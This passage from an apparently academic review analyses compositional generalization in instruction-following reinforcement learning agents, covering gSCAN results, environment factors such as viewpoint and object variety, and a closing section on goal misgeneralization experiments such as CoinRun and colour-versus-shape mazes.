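In a second grid world, modelled on Minecraft, the agents also carried out formulas longer than any in training. This is weaker evidence about learning, because the hand-written program ordered the tasks and the network only handled one basic task at a time. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) and *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) study zero-shot following of instructions written in linear temporal logic, a more expressive language.

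### The gSCAN tests

Ruis and colleagues covered more kinds of combination in gSCAN, the benchmark that includes the "small circle" test described earlier. A typical command is "push the small red square while spinning". The objects are circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes, usually on a 6 by 6 grid.

Models in gSCAN learn from more than 300,000 demonstrations, not from reward. Each demonstration pairs a command and the whole starting grid with the correct sequence of actions. Because the models don't have to find these actions by trial and error, their failures can't be due to poor exploration. Ruis and colleagues thought adding reinforcement learning was unlikely to help models pick out the target or learn from a few examples, though it might help with longer routes.

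gSCAN is stricter than a task with reward in one respect. The model has to write out the whole action sequence without seeing the results of its actions, and one wrong action makes the entire answer wrong. A reward-trained agent looks again after every step and can often correct a mistake. A low gSCAN score can therefore come from trouble writing out the actions, even when the model has understood the words.

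The baseline model uses LSTMs to process the command and produce the actions, and a convolutional network to process the grid. It got 98% of commands right on the test where nothing was withheld from training. The table shows its scores on the other tests.

| Withheld from training | What a compositional learner would do | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases that call a yellow square "yellow" | Combine "yellow" and "square" for an object it knows only as "the square" | 55% |
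| Red squares as targets | Combine "red" and "square" to pick an object it has met only in the background | 24% |
| Calling a circle of size 2 "small" | Compare the circle with the others present | 35% |
| Targets to the south-west | Combine walking west with walking south | 0% |
| Pushing squares of size 3 | Infer from pulling them that they are heavy and need two pushes per step | 93% |
| All but one example of "cautiously" | Look both ways before each step | 0% |
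| "Pull" together with "while spinning" | Spin and pull in alternation, as it has learned to spin and push | 23% |
| Routes of more than 15 actions | Apply the same rules for longer | 2% |

The colour-shape scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 39 points for yellow squares and 22 for red ones. When the command included "the red square", the baseline was right 8% of the time, compared with 17% for picking an object at random. It may have learned to avoid red squares, which were only ever distractors in training. Ruis and colleagues also tried adding artificial training examples in which interchangeable words swapped places. This raised the score on red squares to 79%, but the added examples showed red squares as targets, which the test was meant to keep out of training.

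The 35% for small circles overstates what the model had learned about "small". If the command also named a colour, the grid always contained two circles of that colour, so a model that ignored "small" would be right half the time. The baseline scored 53% on these commands.

Pushing heavy squares was the one clear success. The model had seen more than 7,000 examples of pulling these squares and more than 32,000 of pushing other shapes of the same size. Each step took two actions in all of these examples, so a simple rule about size was enough for the model to succeed.

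The south-west test shows that a model trained on every part of a route can still fail to combine them. Suppose the agent starts facing east. To go west, it turns left twice and walks. To go north-east, it walks, turns left and walks again. Both routes occur in training. To go south-west, it must combine them by turning left twice, walking, turning left and walking again. The baseline never produced a correct south-west route, even though its attention weights pointed to the right square and it ended in the correct row or column 63% of the time.

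This failure probably matters less for an agent that acts one step at a time. Once such an agent has walked far enough west, the target lies directly south, which is a familiar situation. The baseline, by contrast, had to plan the turn before moving.

Adverbs change every step of a route, and fifty demonstrations of "cautiously" raised the baseline model's score only to 5%. The model was trained on more than 66,000 examples each of "while spinning" and "pull", but combined the two correctly less than a quarter of the time. Length had an even sharper effect. After training on routes of up to 15 actions, the model got 19% of 16-action routes right, 2% of 17-action routes and almost none beyond that.

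### What later models solved

A year later, a more general network solved most of the tests that depend on finding the right object. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, used a *Transformer*, a network with learned weights that set how much information each part of the input takes from every other part. Their version has *cross-modal attention*, which passes information between the words and the grid cells in both directions. It scored at least 99% on the tests with yellow squares, red squares, small circles and heavy squares. Without cross-modal attention, the score on the red-square test fell to 32%.

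Some other designs did poorly on relative size, perhaps because it depends on comparing objects. Qiu and colleagues also tested FiLM, which resembles the gated attention described earlier and uses the instruction to scale and shift each feature map. It scored 94% on yellow squares but only 32% on small circles. Amplifying a feature map that responds to a certain size doesn't help much if the same circle can be small in one grid and large in another. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* (Gao, Huang and Mooney, 2020) describes a model that compares objects by passing information between them. It reached 87% on small circles.

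Qiu and colleagues' Transformer still scored 0% on south-west targets, 0% on "cautiously" and 22% on pulling while spinning. It also needed a lot of data for a language with so few words. Its scores on most tests dropped sharply when it was trained on less than about 40% of the 360,000 examples.

They then used harder commands that locate the target by a landmark, such as "a blue square north of a red circle". Each grid contained decoys, so a model had to use the relation to find the target.

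| Withheld from training | With cross-modal attention | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 93% |
| Red squares as target or landmark | 64% | 47% |
| Green squares together with blue circles | 95% | 93% |
| Yellow squares as target | 50% | 11% |
| Targets directly north of the landmark | 59% | 86% |
| Targets south-west of the landmark | 50% | 87% |

Cross-modal attention helped with new objects but hurt with new directions, so neither version was better overall at combining words. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the version with cross-modal attention overfitted the training examples. Two years later, *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning* (Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin, 2023) reported that another Transformer scored at least 99% on the withheld objects and just over 80% on each of the two withheld directions.

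Their main result is that their method, DemoGen, reached 80% on commands to pull an object while spinning. For each command, DemoGen generates up to 16 related commands for the same grid, such as pulling the object normally or pushing it while spinning. One Transformer predicts the actions for these commands, and a second uses them as examples when it predicts the actions for the original command. During training, the action symbols are randomly shuffled, so "walk" might stand for "turn right", and the second Transformer has to infer each symbol's meaning from the examples.

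DemoGen scored only 3% on south-west targets and 0% on "cautiously" because the training data contain few examples of the patterns these tests require. Only 6% of the data match the south-west pattern, and almost none match "cautiously". Many examples match the pattern for spinning and then pulling, which is the same as the pattern for spinning and then pushing with one symbol replaced. DemoGen's 80% on spinning and then pulling may therefore come more from putting a new action into a familiar pattern than from combining a verb with an adverb.

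More specialised designs do better on adverbs. *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation* (2022) trains modules separately, including one for navigation and one that transforms the action sequence, and connects them for the test. According to Spilsbury and colleagues, this approach does well on both adverb tests, and a different specialised network with extra supervision beats DemoGen on pulling while spinning. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, report state-of-the-art results on gSCAN with a language model that translates each command into logic and a logic program that works out the answer. Much of the structure in these systems comes from their designers, as it does with Oh and colleagues' analogy objective.

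### Are these the right tests?

The MIT thesis *Baba is AI* (Jens, 2023) criticises such benchmarks as ad hoc. Their designers choose tasks without a formal account of the possible generalizations, so nobody can tell whether the tasks cover them all or how one benchmark compares with another. Jens also objects that the rules of these worlds never change, although agents in the real world will sometimes need to understand and alter rules. Jens therefore proposes describing generalization mathematically, in terms of how an environment is built, and introduces a benchmark in which agents must learn to change the rules. Jens tried supervised and reinforcement learning on a small part of this benchmark.

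The first criticism applies to gSCAN because most of its tests withhold a single combination: one colour-shape pair, one direction, or one verb with one adverb. A score of 0% on south-west routes doesn't show how a model would do if north-east were missing instead. Even the two colour-shape tests gave different results, depending on whether the object had been a target under another name. Withholding many combinations of each kind in turn would show which results hold generally, and grid worlds need little enough compute to make this practical.

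### Which combinations fail

Spilsbury and colleagues divide the gSCAN tests by whether the correct action sequence occurred in training. Walking to a red square takes the same actions as walking to a blue circle in the same place, so a model that has found the target can reuse an action sequence from training. The tests with yellow squares, small circles and heavy squares are similar, and Transformers handle all of them. South-west routes and unfamiliar pairings of adverb and verb require new action sequences. *Recursive Decoding* (2022) groups south-west routes with long routes for the same reason.

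Qiu and colleagues' results support this division. Their Transformer stopped at the right place 98% of the time for "cautiously" and 88% of the time for pulling while spinning, but it usually got there in the wrong manner. The successes in 3D rooms also fit, since going to an object with a new colour-shape pair needs no new movements, and Hill and colleagues' agent could lift every object with the same routine. Oh and colleagues' agents are an exception. They failed on new verb-object pairs that should have needed only familiar actions.

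Models can also fail when the actions are familiar. They had trouble walking to a square north of a circle when that relation was new, even though the walking was ordinary. *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (2022) covers ReaSCAN, a version of gSCAN whose commands contain relative clauses. Spilsbury and colleagues found that an ordinary Transformer scored only 19% on ReaSCAN when the test commands had one more nested clause than the training commands, while DemoGen scored 66%. "Not" and "or" caused similar trouble for some of León and colleagues' agents. In these cases the agent has to relate objects to each other, rule one out or keep track of how the clauses fit together, so it can't find the target just by checking a list of properties. "Find the red ball" requires none of this and no new movements, so it is among the easiest combinations to get right.

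## Experiments that change the environment: viewpoint, variety and interaction

Most of the comparisons so far keep the task the same and change the network. Hill and colleagues instead kept the standard agent, which has no component designed to help it combine words, and changed the environment in which it learned. They varied how many objects it met, the viewpoint from which it saw them, whether it could walk up to them, and whether it received any words. In the abstract of an early version of their paper, they reported "strong emergent systematic generalisation". In the abstract of the published version, *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent*, they conclude more cautiously that the degree of generalization "can depend critically on particulars of the environment". If they are right, an agent can learn its words well or poorly from the same instructions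 and reward rule, depending on details such as where the camera is.

### Learning "not" from more objects

In the negation experiment, the agent stood in a room with two different objects. It earned a reward for finding the box if the instruction was "find a box", and for finding the other object if the instruction was "find a not box". The agent learned to find every object by name, but training used "not" with only some of them. The test used "not" with eight others, including a teddy, a rubber duck and a tennis ball. The chance level was 50%.

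| Objects used with "not" in training | Training instructions | New "not" instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent trained on six objects had learned "not candle" as a name for the other five: the basketball, the book, the bottle, the comb and the block. An agent could earn full reward in training this way without learning what "not" means in general.

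Their guess explains why the agent didn't understand "not duck", but it doesn't quite explain a score below 50%. If the room contains a duck and a teddy, a list of training objects gives the agent no reason to prefer either one. If the other object is a book, the list leads it to the right answer. The word "duck" most likely drew the agent towards the duck. The agent had earned many rewards by going to the duck on hearing that word, and it had never learned that "not" reverses the instruction, so it may have treated some of the new phrases as plain requests for a duck.

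León and colleagues reproduced the reversal in their Minecraft-like grid world, using the same type of vision network and 20 training objects. An agent trained until its performance levelled off scored 1.18 with reliable "not" instructions and 1.61 with deceptive ones, so it leaned towards the object the instruction excluded. The version that had done best on a separate set of withheld objects mostly followed "not", scoring 3.09 with reliable instructions and 1.26 with deceptive ones. Scores for instructions without "not" differed little between the two, at 3.08 and 1.34 for the fully trained agent and 3.30 and 1.10 for the selected version.

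This result suggests a second possible explanation for the scores with 6, 40 and 100 objects. The agents trained with 100 objects reached only 91% on their training instructions, so they had fitted those instructions less closely than the agents trained with six. If overfitting is what makes agents get "not" wrong, a larger training set may help partly by delaying it. Hill and colleagues did not select earlier versions of their agents in this way, so their scores don't show how much of the improvement came from this delay. León and colleagues also note that all of their networks could earn more reward in training if allowed to overfit, so choosing a version by training reward alone would favour one that gets "not" wrong.

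The conditions also differed in the kinds of objects used, not only the number. The set of 40 contains the original six and adds more household items and some vehicles, while the set of 100 consists mostly of other things, such as a sofa, a wardrobe and a dishwasher. Hill and colleagues give no spread for these scores, so it is hard to judge how far 60% is from guessing. The 78% score does not necessarily mean that the agent had a general grasp of "not", because an agent that always followed "not" for four or five of the eight test words and guessed for the others would score between 75% and 81%.

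The upward trend probably still holds, since it covers 38 points and Hill and colleagues note that larger training sets usually help neural networks. But León and colleagues' results make the figure of about 100 objects much less certain.

### The same task from above and from the agent's position

Hill and colleagues next compared a grid world with a 3D room. On held-out colour-shape pairs, agents averaged 91% in the grid, compared with the 97% described earlier for 3D. The gap was much larger when the task was to put an object on a bed.

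This version of the putting task had only ten objects. The agent learned to lift all ten and to put three on the bed, and was then tested on putting the other seven there. In the 9 by 9 grid, the agent was a white square that could move up, down, left or right. It picked up an object by stepping onto its square, then carried it on its head, where the object hid the agent from view. Stepping onto the bed while carrying something ended the episode, and the agent got a reward if the object was the right one.

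At first, the agent saw the whole grid from above, in an image that stayed still as the agent moved. Other agents had an egocentric view, which kept them at the centre of the image.

| Environment and view | Training | New objects | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view of the whole room | 99% | 40% | 14 |
| Grid, egocentric window of 5 by 5 squares | 93% | 60% | 14 |
| Grid, egocentric window that shows the whole room | not reported | 64% | 4 |
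| Grid, fixed view, agent visible behind its load | not reported | 38% | 7 |
| 3D room | 99% | 63% | 6 |

If each room contained three small objects, as in the original putting task, an agent that put a random one on the bed would succeed a third of the time. The fixed-view agents may have done little better than that.

An egocentric view may help because it reduces the number of situations the agent has to learn. Suppose the agent is holding a mug and has to reach the bed. In a fixed view from above, the right move depends on the positions of both the agent and the bed, and a 9 by 9 grid allows 81 × 80 = 6,480 combinations. With the agent always at the centre of the view, the right move depends only on where the bed is relative to the agent, which leaves 17 × 17 − 1 = 288 possibilities. What the agent learns in one corner of the room therefore applies in the others.

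*Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (2020) illustrates this with a simple agent that learns not to walk into a wall on its left. With a fixed view, training changes only the connection weights for the agent's current square, so the agent learns little or nothing about what to do two squares further along the same wall. Convolutional filters reduce this problem because they detect a mug in the same way anywhere in the image. But in Hill and colleagues' agent, the layers after the filters have separate weights for each position, so the agent still has to learn what a mug in each place means for its next move.

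#### How strong the evidence is

Each of these conditions had five agents with different random starting weights. To judge whether a gap might be luck, Hill and colleagues used a t-test, which for groups of five calculates

t = (M₁ − M₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 5),

where M₁ and M₂ are the two average scores and s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the change of environment made no difference. The table gives the t values that Hill and colleagues report next to values recalculated from their rounded averages and spreads.

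| Comparison | Gap in points | Reported t | Recalculated t | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-shape pairs, 3D room and grid | 6 | 1.38 | 1.4 | about 0.2 |
| Putting, 3D room and fixed view | 23 | 3.48 | 3.4 | 0.008 to 0.01 |
| Putting, 5 by 5 window and fixed view | 20 | 2.35 | 2.3 | 0.047 to 0.054 |
| Putting, whole-room window and fixed view | 24 | none | 3.7 | about 0.006 |

Rounding explains the small differences in t. The colour-shape gap could easily be chance, as Hill and colleagues say. They report p < 0.005 for the gap between 3D and grid agents on putting, but a t of 3.48 gives that only in a one-sided test, which ignores gaps in the unexpected direction. The two-sided value is about 0.008. It rises to about 0.02 in a test that allows for unequal spreads, which seems fairer because the grid agents varied more than twice as much as the 3D agents. The gap is probably real,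 but less certain than the reported p-value suggests.

Hill and colleagues have weaker evidence that the egocentric view helps. The p-value for the 20-point gain is right at the usual threshold of 0.05, and the data are consistent with a true effect anywhere from about zero to 40 points. Their appendix also gives the fixed-view score as 42% instead of the 40% in the main table, which would raise the p-value to about 0.08.

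The clearest evidence in the experiment that an egocentric view helps comes from a control that Hill and colleagues ran for a different reason. The 5 by 5 window hides most of the room, so the agent has to remember where things are, and this practice might explain its better generalization. To check, they gave other agents an egocentric window twice as large as the room, which kept everything in view. These agents scored 64%, so hiding part of the room was not necessary. Hill and colleagues compared this score only with the smaller window's 60%, but the evidence for an egocentric view comes from comparing it with the fixed view's score.

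The larger window required a coarser image, with 7 by 7 pixels for each square instead of 9 by 9. Hill and colleagues trained agents with a fixed view at the larger size to check whether this affected the result, but they don't report the score. The coarser image probably didn't cause the improvement, because León and colleagues found that a poor fit between a network's filters and the squares hurt generalization more often than it helped. By their measure, the filters in this type of network fit squares of 9 pixels but would not fit squares of 7.

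All agents in a condition also had the same seven test objects. The p-values therefore account for chance variation in training but not in the choice of objects, and a different seven might have given a larger or smaller gap.

#### Combining words or keeping track of itself

Even if the egocentric view helps, it may not improve the agent's understanding of language. When a fixed-view agent picks up a teddy, the teddy replaces the white square that marks the agent's position, and the agent must remember that the teddy now shows where it is. An egocentric agent is always in the middle of its view. The fixed-view agent might therefore understand "put the teddy on the bed" but lose track of its own position on the way.

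Hill and colleagues tested this by showing the agent's white square behind whatever it carried. The agent scored 38%, no better than when the object hid it. They suggest that carrying only three objects to the bed may not be enough to teach the agent to tell itself apart from the object on top of it. In 3D, the agent sees each object it carries from many angles and against many backgrounds.

That suggestion is plausible, but if the agent can't recognise itself behind a teddy, its failure is at least partly one of vision, and the control doesn't rule this out. Separate scores for picking up the right object and for taking it to the bed would help to tell the possible causes apart. Hill and colleagues found that the grid agent sometimes put the wrong object on the bed, which could be a failure to combine the words, and sometimes ran out of time without doing anything decisive, as one would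 expect if it couldn't tell where it was.

Besides viewpoint, the 3D room differs from the grid in having realistic objects, 26 actions instead of four, and longer episodes, since finding an object takes about 20 actions instead of six. Yet the egocentric grid agents scored 60% and 64%, about the same as the 3D agents' 63%. Realism therefore seems to add little on this task once the viewpoint is egocentric, although a true difference of several points could go unnoticed with so few agents.

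#### Viewpoint in games without instructions

In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) tested viewpoint separately from language. They trained actor-critic agents on 2D arcade games and changed the image in up to three ways: centring it on the agent, cropping it to the agent's surroundings, and rotating it so the agent always faced up. In Zelda, the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies. The simple version has no enemies or walls, and its key and door are always to the agent's left in training and to its right in the test. In Solarfox, the agent collects diamonds while avoiding bullets and the edge of the screen. The table gives the average win rate of three agents on levels they had not trained on.

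| Image | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0% | 0.4% | 49% |
| Centred | 4% | 1% | 86% |
| Turned | 71% | 1% | 2% |
| Centred and turned | 49% | 1% | 55% |
| Centred and cropped | 15% | 5% | 91% |
| Centred, cropped and turned | 63% | 22% | 86% |

The agents with the unchanged image won every training level of simple Zelda but no test level, so a fixed view can prevent generalization even when the task involves no words and hardly any obstacles. Turning the image helped most in simple Zelda, but it ruined the agents' performance in Solarfox, where centring helped most. In a fourth game, Boulderdash, no version won more than 1% of new levels.

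Hill and colleagues' whole-room window centres the image on the agent, and their 5 by 5 window also crops it. In a 3D room, the view also turns with the agent. The results from the games support the idea that an agent-centred image often helps, but they give no reason to expect a 20-point gain in another task.

In Ye and colleagues' early runs of simple Zelda, the agents won almost no test levels even when the image was centred, cropped and rotated. Rotating the image also rotated the small picture of the agent, and the agents used its pixels to work out which way was left in the original game. Ye and colleagues fixed this by replacing the picture with a plain square. An egocentric view therefore helps only if it removes the information the agent would otherwise memorise.

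### Three objects or eighteen

In Hill and colleagues' original putting task, an agent that had practised putting with about 18 objects placed new objects correctly more than 90% of the time. In the version built for comparison with the grid, an agent that had practised with three objects in the same kind of 3D room succeeded 63% of the time. This gap of nearly 30 points is larger than any of the gaps between viewpoints.

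Hill and colleagues did not design this as a comparison, and the tasks differ in other ways. The original had a tray as well as a bed, nearly three times as many objects, and different test objects. The agent had also practised putting almost two thirds of its objects, compared with three out of ten in the smaller version. The tray can't explain the higher score, because a choice of two surfaces makes the task harder. The larger number of names might have helped, since an agent that has to tell 28 objects apart gets more practice at linking nouns to what it sees. That would also be an effect of variety, though not of variety in the objects the agent practised putting.

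Oh and colleagues' agents also learned in a 3D world, but with only seven types of object, and they scored low on new verb-object pairs. This fits the idea that a good viewpoint can't make up for too few objects. Viewpoint may also matter less when training covers most combinations, since the fixed-view grid agents reached 91% on held-out colour-shape pairs after training on 96 of the 100 pairs. Testing both ideas would require varying the number of objects and the viewpoint together, for example by training fixed-view and egocentric agents to put three, ten or thirty objects on the bed.

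### A still image or a moving agent

An agent that walks across a room sees the same object from many positions. Hill and colleagues tested whether this matters by turning the colour-shape task into a classification problem. In the original task, the agent started each episode facing two objects and had to bump into the one that fitted the instruction. The classifier received the instruction and only the first image of the episode, and answered "left" or "right". The two networks were the same except for the last layer, and both learned from the same set of instructions.

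| Learner | Trained pairs | Held-out pairs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with one still image | 95% | 80% | 5 |
| Agent that moves | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Luck in training is not a plausible explanation for the gap on held-out pairs (t = 8.61). The classifier's 80% on these pairs is a weak result, because a rule that ignored one of the two words could score about 75%. The classifier must have used both words on trained pairs, where it reached 95%, but it may have relied mostly on one word for held-out pairs.

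Hill and colleagues conclude that moving around leads to more systematic generalization. Their comparison shows that being an agent helps, but it doesn't show which aspect of being an agent is responsible. The classifier saw the objects only from the starting distance, which Hill and colleagues suggest made some differences hard to detect in training. That distance would also lower its test score, whereas the agent could walk up to the objects during the test. Part of the agent's advantage may therefore come from seeing the objects more clearly and not from having learned more general word meanings.

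The two learners also had different training objectives, since the classifier learned by raising the probability it gave to the correct answer and the agent learned from reward. There is no obvious reason why reward would improve generalization to new combinations, but the experiment does not rule this out.

Hill and colleagues emphasise the difference in the number of images. They compare the agent's many views to data augmentation, the practice of enlarging a training set with altered copies of its images. If this is the whole explanation, the agent doesn't need to control its own movement, and a classifier trained on snapshots from many positions, or on recordings of another agent's walks, should do just as well. Hill and colleagues report neither experiment, so their evidence doesn't justify calling the factor "active perception".

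Qiu and colleagues' Transformer solved gSCAN's two colour-shape tests after learning from still grids seen from above, without acting. Interaction is therefore not necessary if the network suits the task and has enough data. In the putting experiment, egocentric grid agents matched the 3D agents despite seeing far less varied images, which suggests that varied views are not a large advantage in every task.

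In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (2020), a later paper by Hill and other colleagues, an agent had to learn nonsense names for objects and use them within the same episode. It could do this with new objects only if its memory returned several stored moments for each query. The paper takes this as a sign that multiple views of the same object drive generalization. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment changed the agent's memory and not the views it received.

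### The task without words

Regular instructions might themselves teach an agent to divide the world into colours and shapes. To test this, Hill and colleagues designed a grid-world task that an agent could do with or without words. Each grid contained four objects of one colour and shape and four of another, such as red squares and red circles. The agent earned +1 for each object of the correct type, and the episode ended when it had collected all four or touched a wrong one. The two types always shared either their colour or their shape, and the test used colour-shape combinations that had not appeared in training.

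Some agents received an instruction that named the correct type. The others had to pick an object at random, see whether it earned a reward, and then collect the rest of that type. For a fair comparison, Hill and colleagues counted only episodes in which the agent's first object was correct.

| Condition | Training combinations | New combinations | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| With words | 97% | 88% | 9 |
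| Without words | 93% | 87% | 6 |

Both groups did well on new combinations, and performance dropped slightly less in the group without words. Hill and colleagues cautiously conclude that language was not a large factor in the generalization they observed, and certainly not a necessary one.

The last part of that conclusion follows, but only for this kind of task. An agent without words that has just earned a point by touching a red square can succeed by looking for more things that look the same. It needs to distinguish a red square from a red circle, but it doesn't need separate concepts of "red" and "square" that it could combine in response to a new phrase.

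The way of counting also makes it hard to tell what the words contribute. An instruction matters most for the first choice, because after one correct object the agent with words can switch to comparing as well. Hill and colleagues left out every episode in which the first choice was wrong, which removed the errors that would show whether the agent understood the new phrase. The 88% may therefore measure mostly the same ability as the 87%. The result does suggest that the agent's vision copes with new colour-shape combinations whether or not it learned with words. The agent needs that ability before it can follow a new phrase, but the result doesn't show how it connects words to what it sees.

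### Later tests of variety

No published study appears to have repeated the viewpoint or still-image comparisons with the same tasks and more agents. Later research has mostly focused on variety, and little of it changes variety without changing other things too.

In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, agents that trained with three newly named objects in each episode succeeded about 70% of the time when a test episode had five objects and about 50% of the time when it had eight. Training with more objects per episode reduced this drop. An agent that drew its training objects from a set of 20 also handled objects from outside the set almost perfectly. Twenty is fewer than the 100 objects in the negation experiment, but learning a name for a new object is a different task from applying "not" to a new word.

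More recent studies use richer language. *CrafText Benchmark* (2025), by Volovikova and colleagues, tests reward-trained agents in a changing, open-ended world on two kinds of new instruction: rewordings of familiar goals, and familiar tasks with new combinations of objects. This distinguishes agents that can't cope with new phrasing from agents that can't recombine goals. *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) randomly splits its 162 tasks in half, trains on one half and tests on both. It withholds far more than the four colour-shape pairs in Hill and colleagues' test, but a single split can't show how performance changes as training covers more tasks.

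*Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) tries to increase the variety of instructions directly. A language model writes instructions that fit what the agent has already done, so the agent can learn from more instructions than its designers wrote. The paper then tests the agent on instructions it has not seen. Because the paper compares whole training methods, a better score could come from the variety of the instructions or from having more episodes with a useful reward.

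Two studies of text-only language models, which have no body in a simulated world, separate these effects somewhat better. *Forge* (2026) trained a model by reward on either three or ten types of optimization problem. The total amount of data was roughly the same, so the ten-type version had about a third as much per type. The average score on other kinds of task was 53.0 with three types and 53.6 with ten. This 0.6-point gap is too small to support the paper's claim of striking evidence that diversity matters more than quantity, although some individual areas improved by more.

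*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found a larger effect with supervised training, in which the model imitates correct answers. One of its tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. A model that always trained with the same prompt did badly when the instructions changed. Varying the words in the prompt during training greatly improved its performance on new versions. With a fixed prompt, the model could ignore the instructions because they never changed, which resembles a vision shortcut.

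Variety only has this effect if different instructions call for different behaviour. CrafText has over 900 instructions and a vocabulary of more than 1,500 words, but many of its tasks share steps. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains an agent on CrafText, warns that agents may therefore learn general routines that earn reward without linking the words to anything. For example, if most instructions involve collecting wood, an agent can do fairly well by always collecting wood. Hill and colleagues' rooms had far fewer words, but they paired each target with a wrong object that ended the episode, so an agent that ignored the instruction would fail about half the time. Adding one more object that the agent must not touch would push it harder to learn what the words mean than adding a thousand instructions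 that all reward the same routine.

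## What the goal attaches to when training leaves it ambiguous

In most of the experiments so far, training contained enough evidence to settle what each word meant. An agent that has fetched black cubes and black prisms, but lost reward for touching red ones, has enough evidence to treat "black" as a colour. Some experimenters deliberately leave such evidence out by making two features coincide in every training episode. They separate the features only in the test, where the agent's choice shows which of several equally rewarded rules it learned.

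### A word that could name a colour or a shape

*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* describes a test of this kind for single words. An agent in a 3D room with two objects learned ordinary words for colours and shapes, along with a few nonsense words such as "dax". During training, "dax" was always paired with a black pencil, and nothing else was black or a pencil. The agent was then given the word "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. Training had included no blue objects or forks, so each option had one feature of the black pencil and one new feature.

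The test copies an experiment with young children, who tend to assume that a new word refers to an object's shape, a tendency called the *shape bias*. Agents taught eight colour words and no shape words strongly preferred the object of the same colour. Agents taught eight words of each kind also preferred the same colour. Only agents taught 20 shape words and no colour words showed a notable preference for shape.

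The paper suggests that when colour and shape words are equally common, the agent favours colour because it receives colour directly. Each pixel consists of three numbers for red, green and blue, whereas the agent has to work out shape from many pixels at once. Specialising in colour would therefore be the quicker way to earn reward. This explanation is plausible, but the three training regimes don't show exactly what it takes to overcome the preference. The last regime both raised the number of shape words and removed all colour words, so it doesn't show how an agent trained on 20 shape words and eight colour words would behave.

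Measurements inside the network are consistent with this explanation. For this analysis, the researchers added a component that uses the instruction word to weight every position in each of the three layers of visual filters. For colour and shade words, the component put more weight on the early layers, which detect simple patterns. For shape words, it put more on the later layers, which combine those patterns. The visual part of the network was much less active for direction words, such as "left", than for other words, which the paper takes as a sign that the agent links direction words more to its actions than to what it sees. The agent's internal codes for words also formed separate clusters for colours and shapes, although nobody had labelled the words by type. These measurements show where the network processes each type of word, but they don't directly show why "dax" came to mean black.

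### Agents with one goal and no instruction

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that received no words. In one experiment, the agent earned a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in a maze that it viewed from above. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to get there.

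Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from incompetence by comparing how likely the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how likely it would be if it were following a fixed rule without one. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. An agent that had memorised one route, and got stuck when it started from another square, had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for the mazes they propose a likely goal and check whether the behaviour fits.

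Choosing the yellow gem is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training reward was consistent with both goals. The intended goal is clearer in the researchers' experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to dodge obstacles and reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

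Agents went for the coin much more often when its position was random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. It was harder to stop agents relying on location in a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues found that when the cheese always appeared within a square region in the top-right corner, agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

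Random variation may also be an inefficient way to separate the intended goal from something that coincides with it, because an agent can earn nearly full average reward while failing on the rare levels where the two differ. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares random variation with methods that search for levels where the agent has high *regret*, the gap between the reward it earns and the most it could have earned. In randomly generated grid worlds, agents trained on random levels still misgeneralized. The regret-based methods were more robust, but they did not always find the policy they were designed to find.

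The CoinRun agent also shows that "the agent's goal" may not be a single thing. Like the agents in the 3D rooms, it has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Neither learned about the coin. The critic learned to value the end wall, and gave its highest estimates next to it whether or not a coin was there. The actor learned to go right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, whereas an actor that shared the critic's goal would have stopped.

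### Retraining with a different seed

The yellow gem result suggests that the agent had learned "yellow" and not "line". But Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the original software shrank the image before passing it to the agent, so that an object covered only a few pixels or none. The line disappeared in about half of the levels they sampled, and the gem in about a fifth. The agent may often have chosen the gem because it was the only object in view.

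They built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares in which both objects were always visible and the colours were pure. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each one on 1,000 mazes. A competent agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated reaching the same object in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

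Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and several had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. The agents had gone through the same training procedure, so the seed alone could reverse the preference. After the researchers replaced the patterned backgrounds with black, the results with the red line looked much more like those with the green one.

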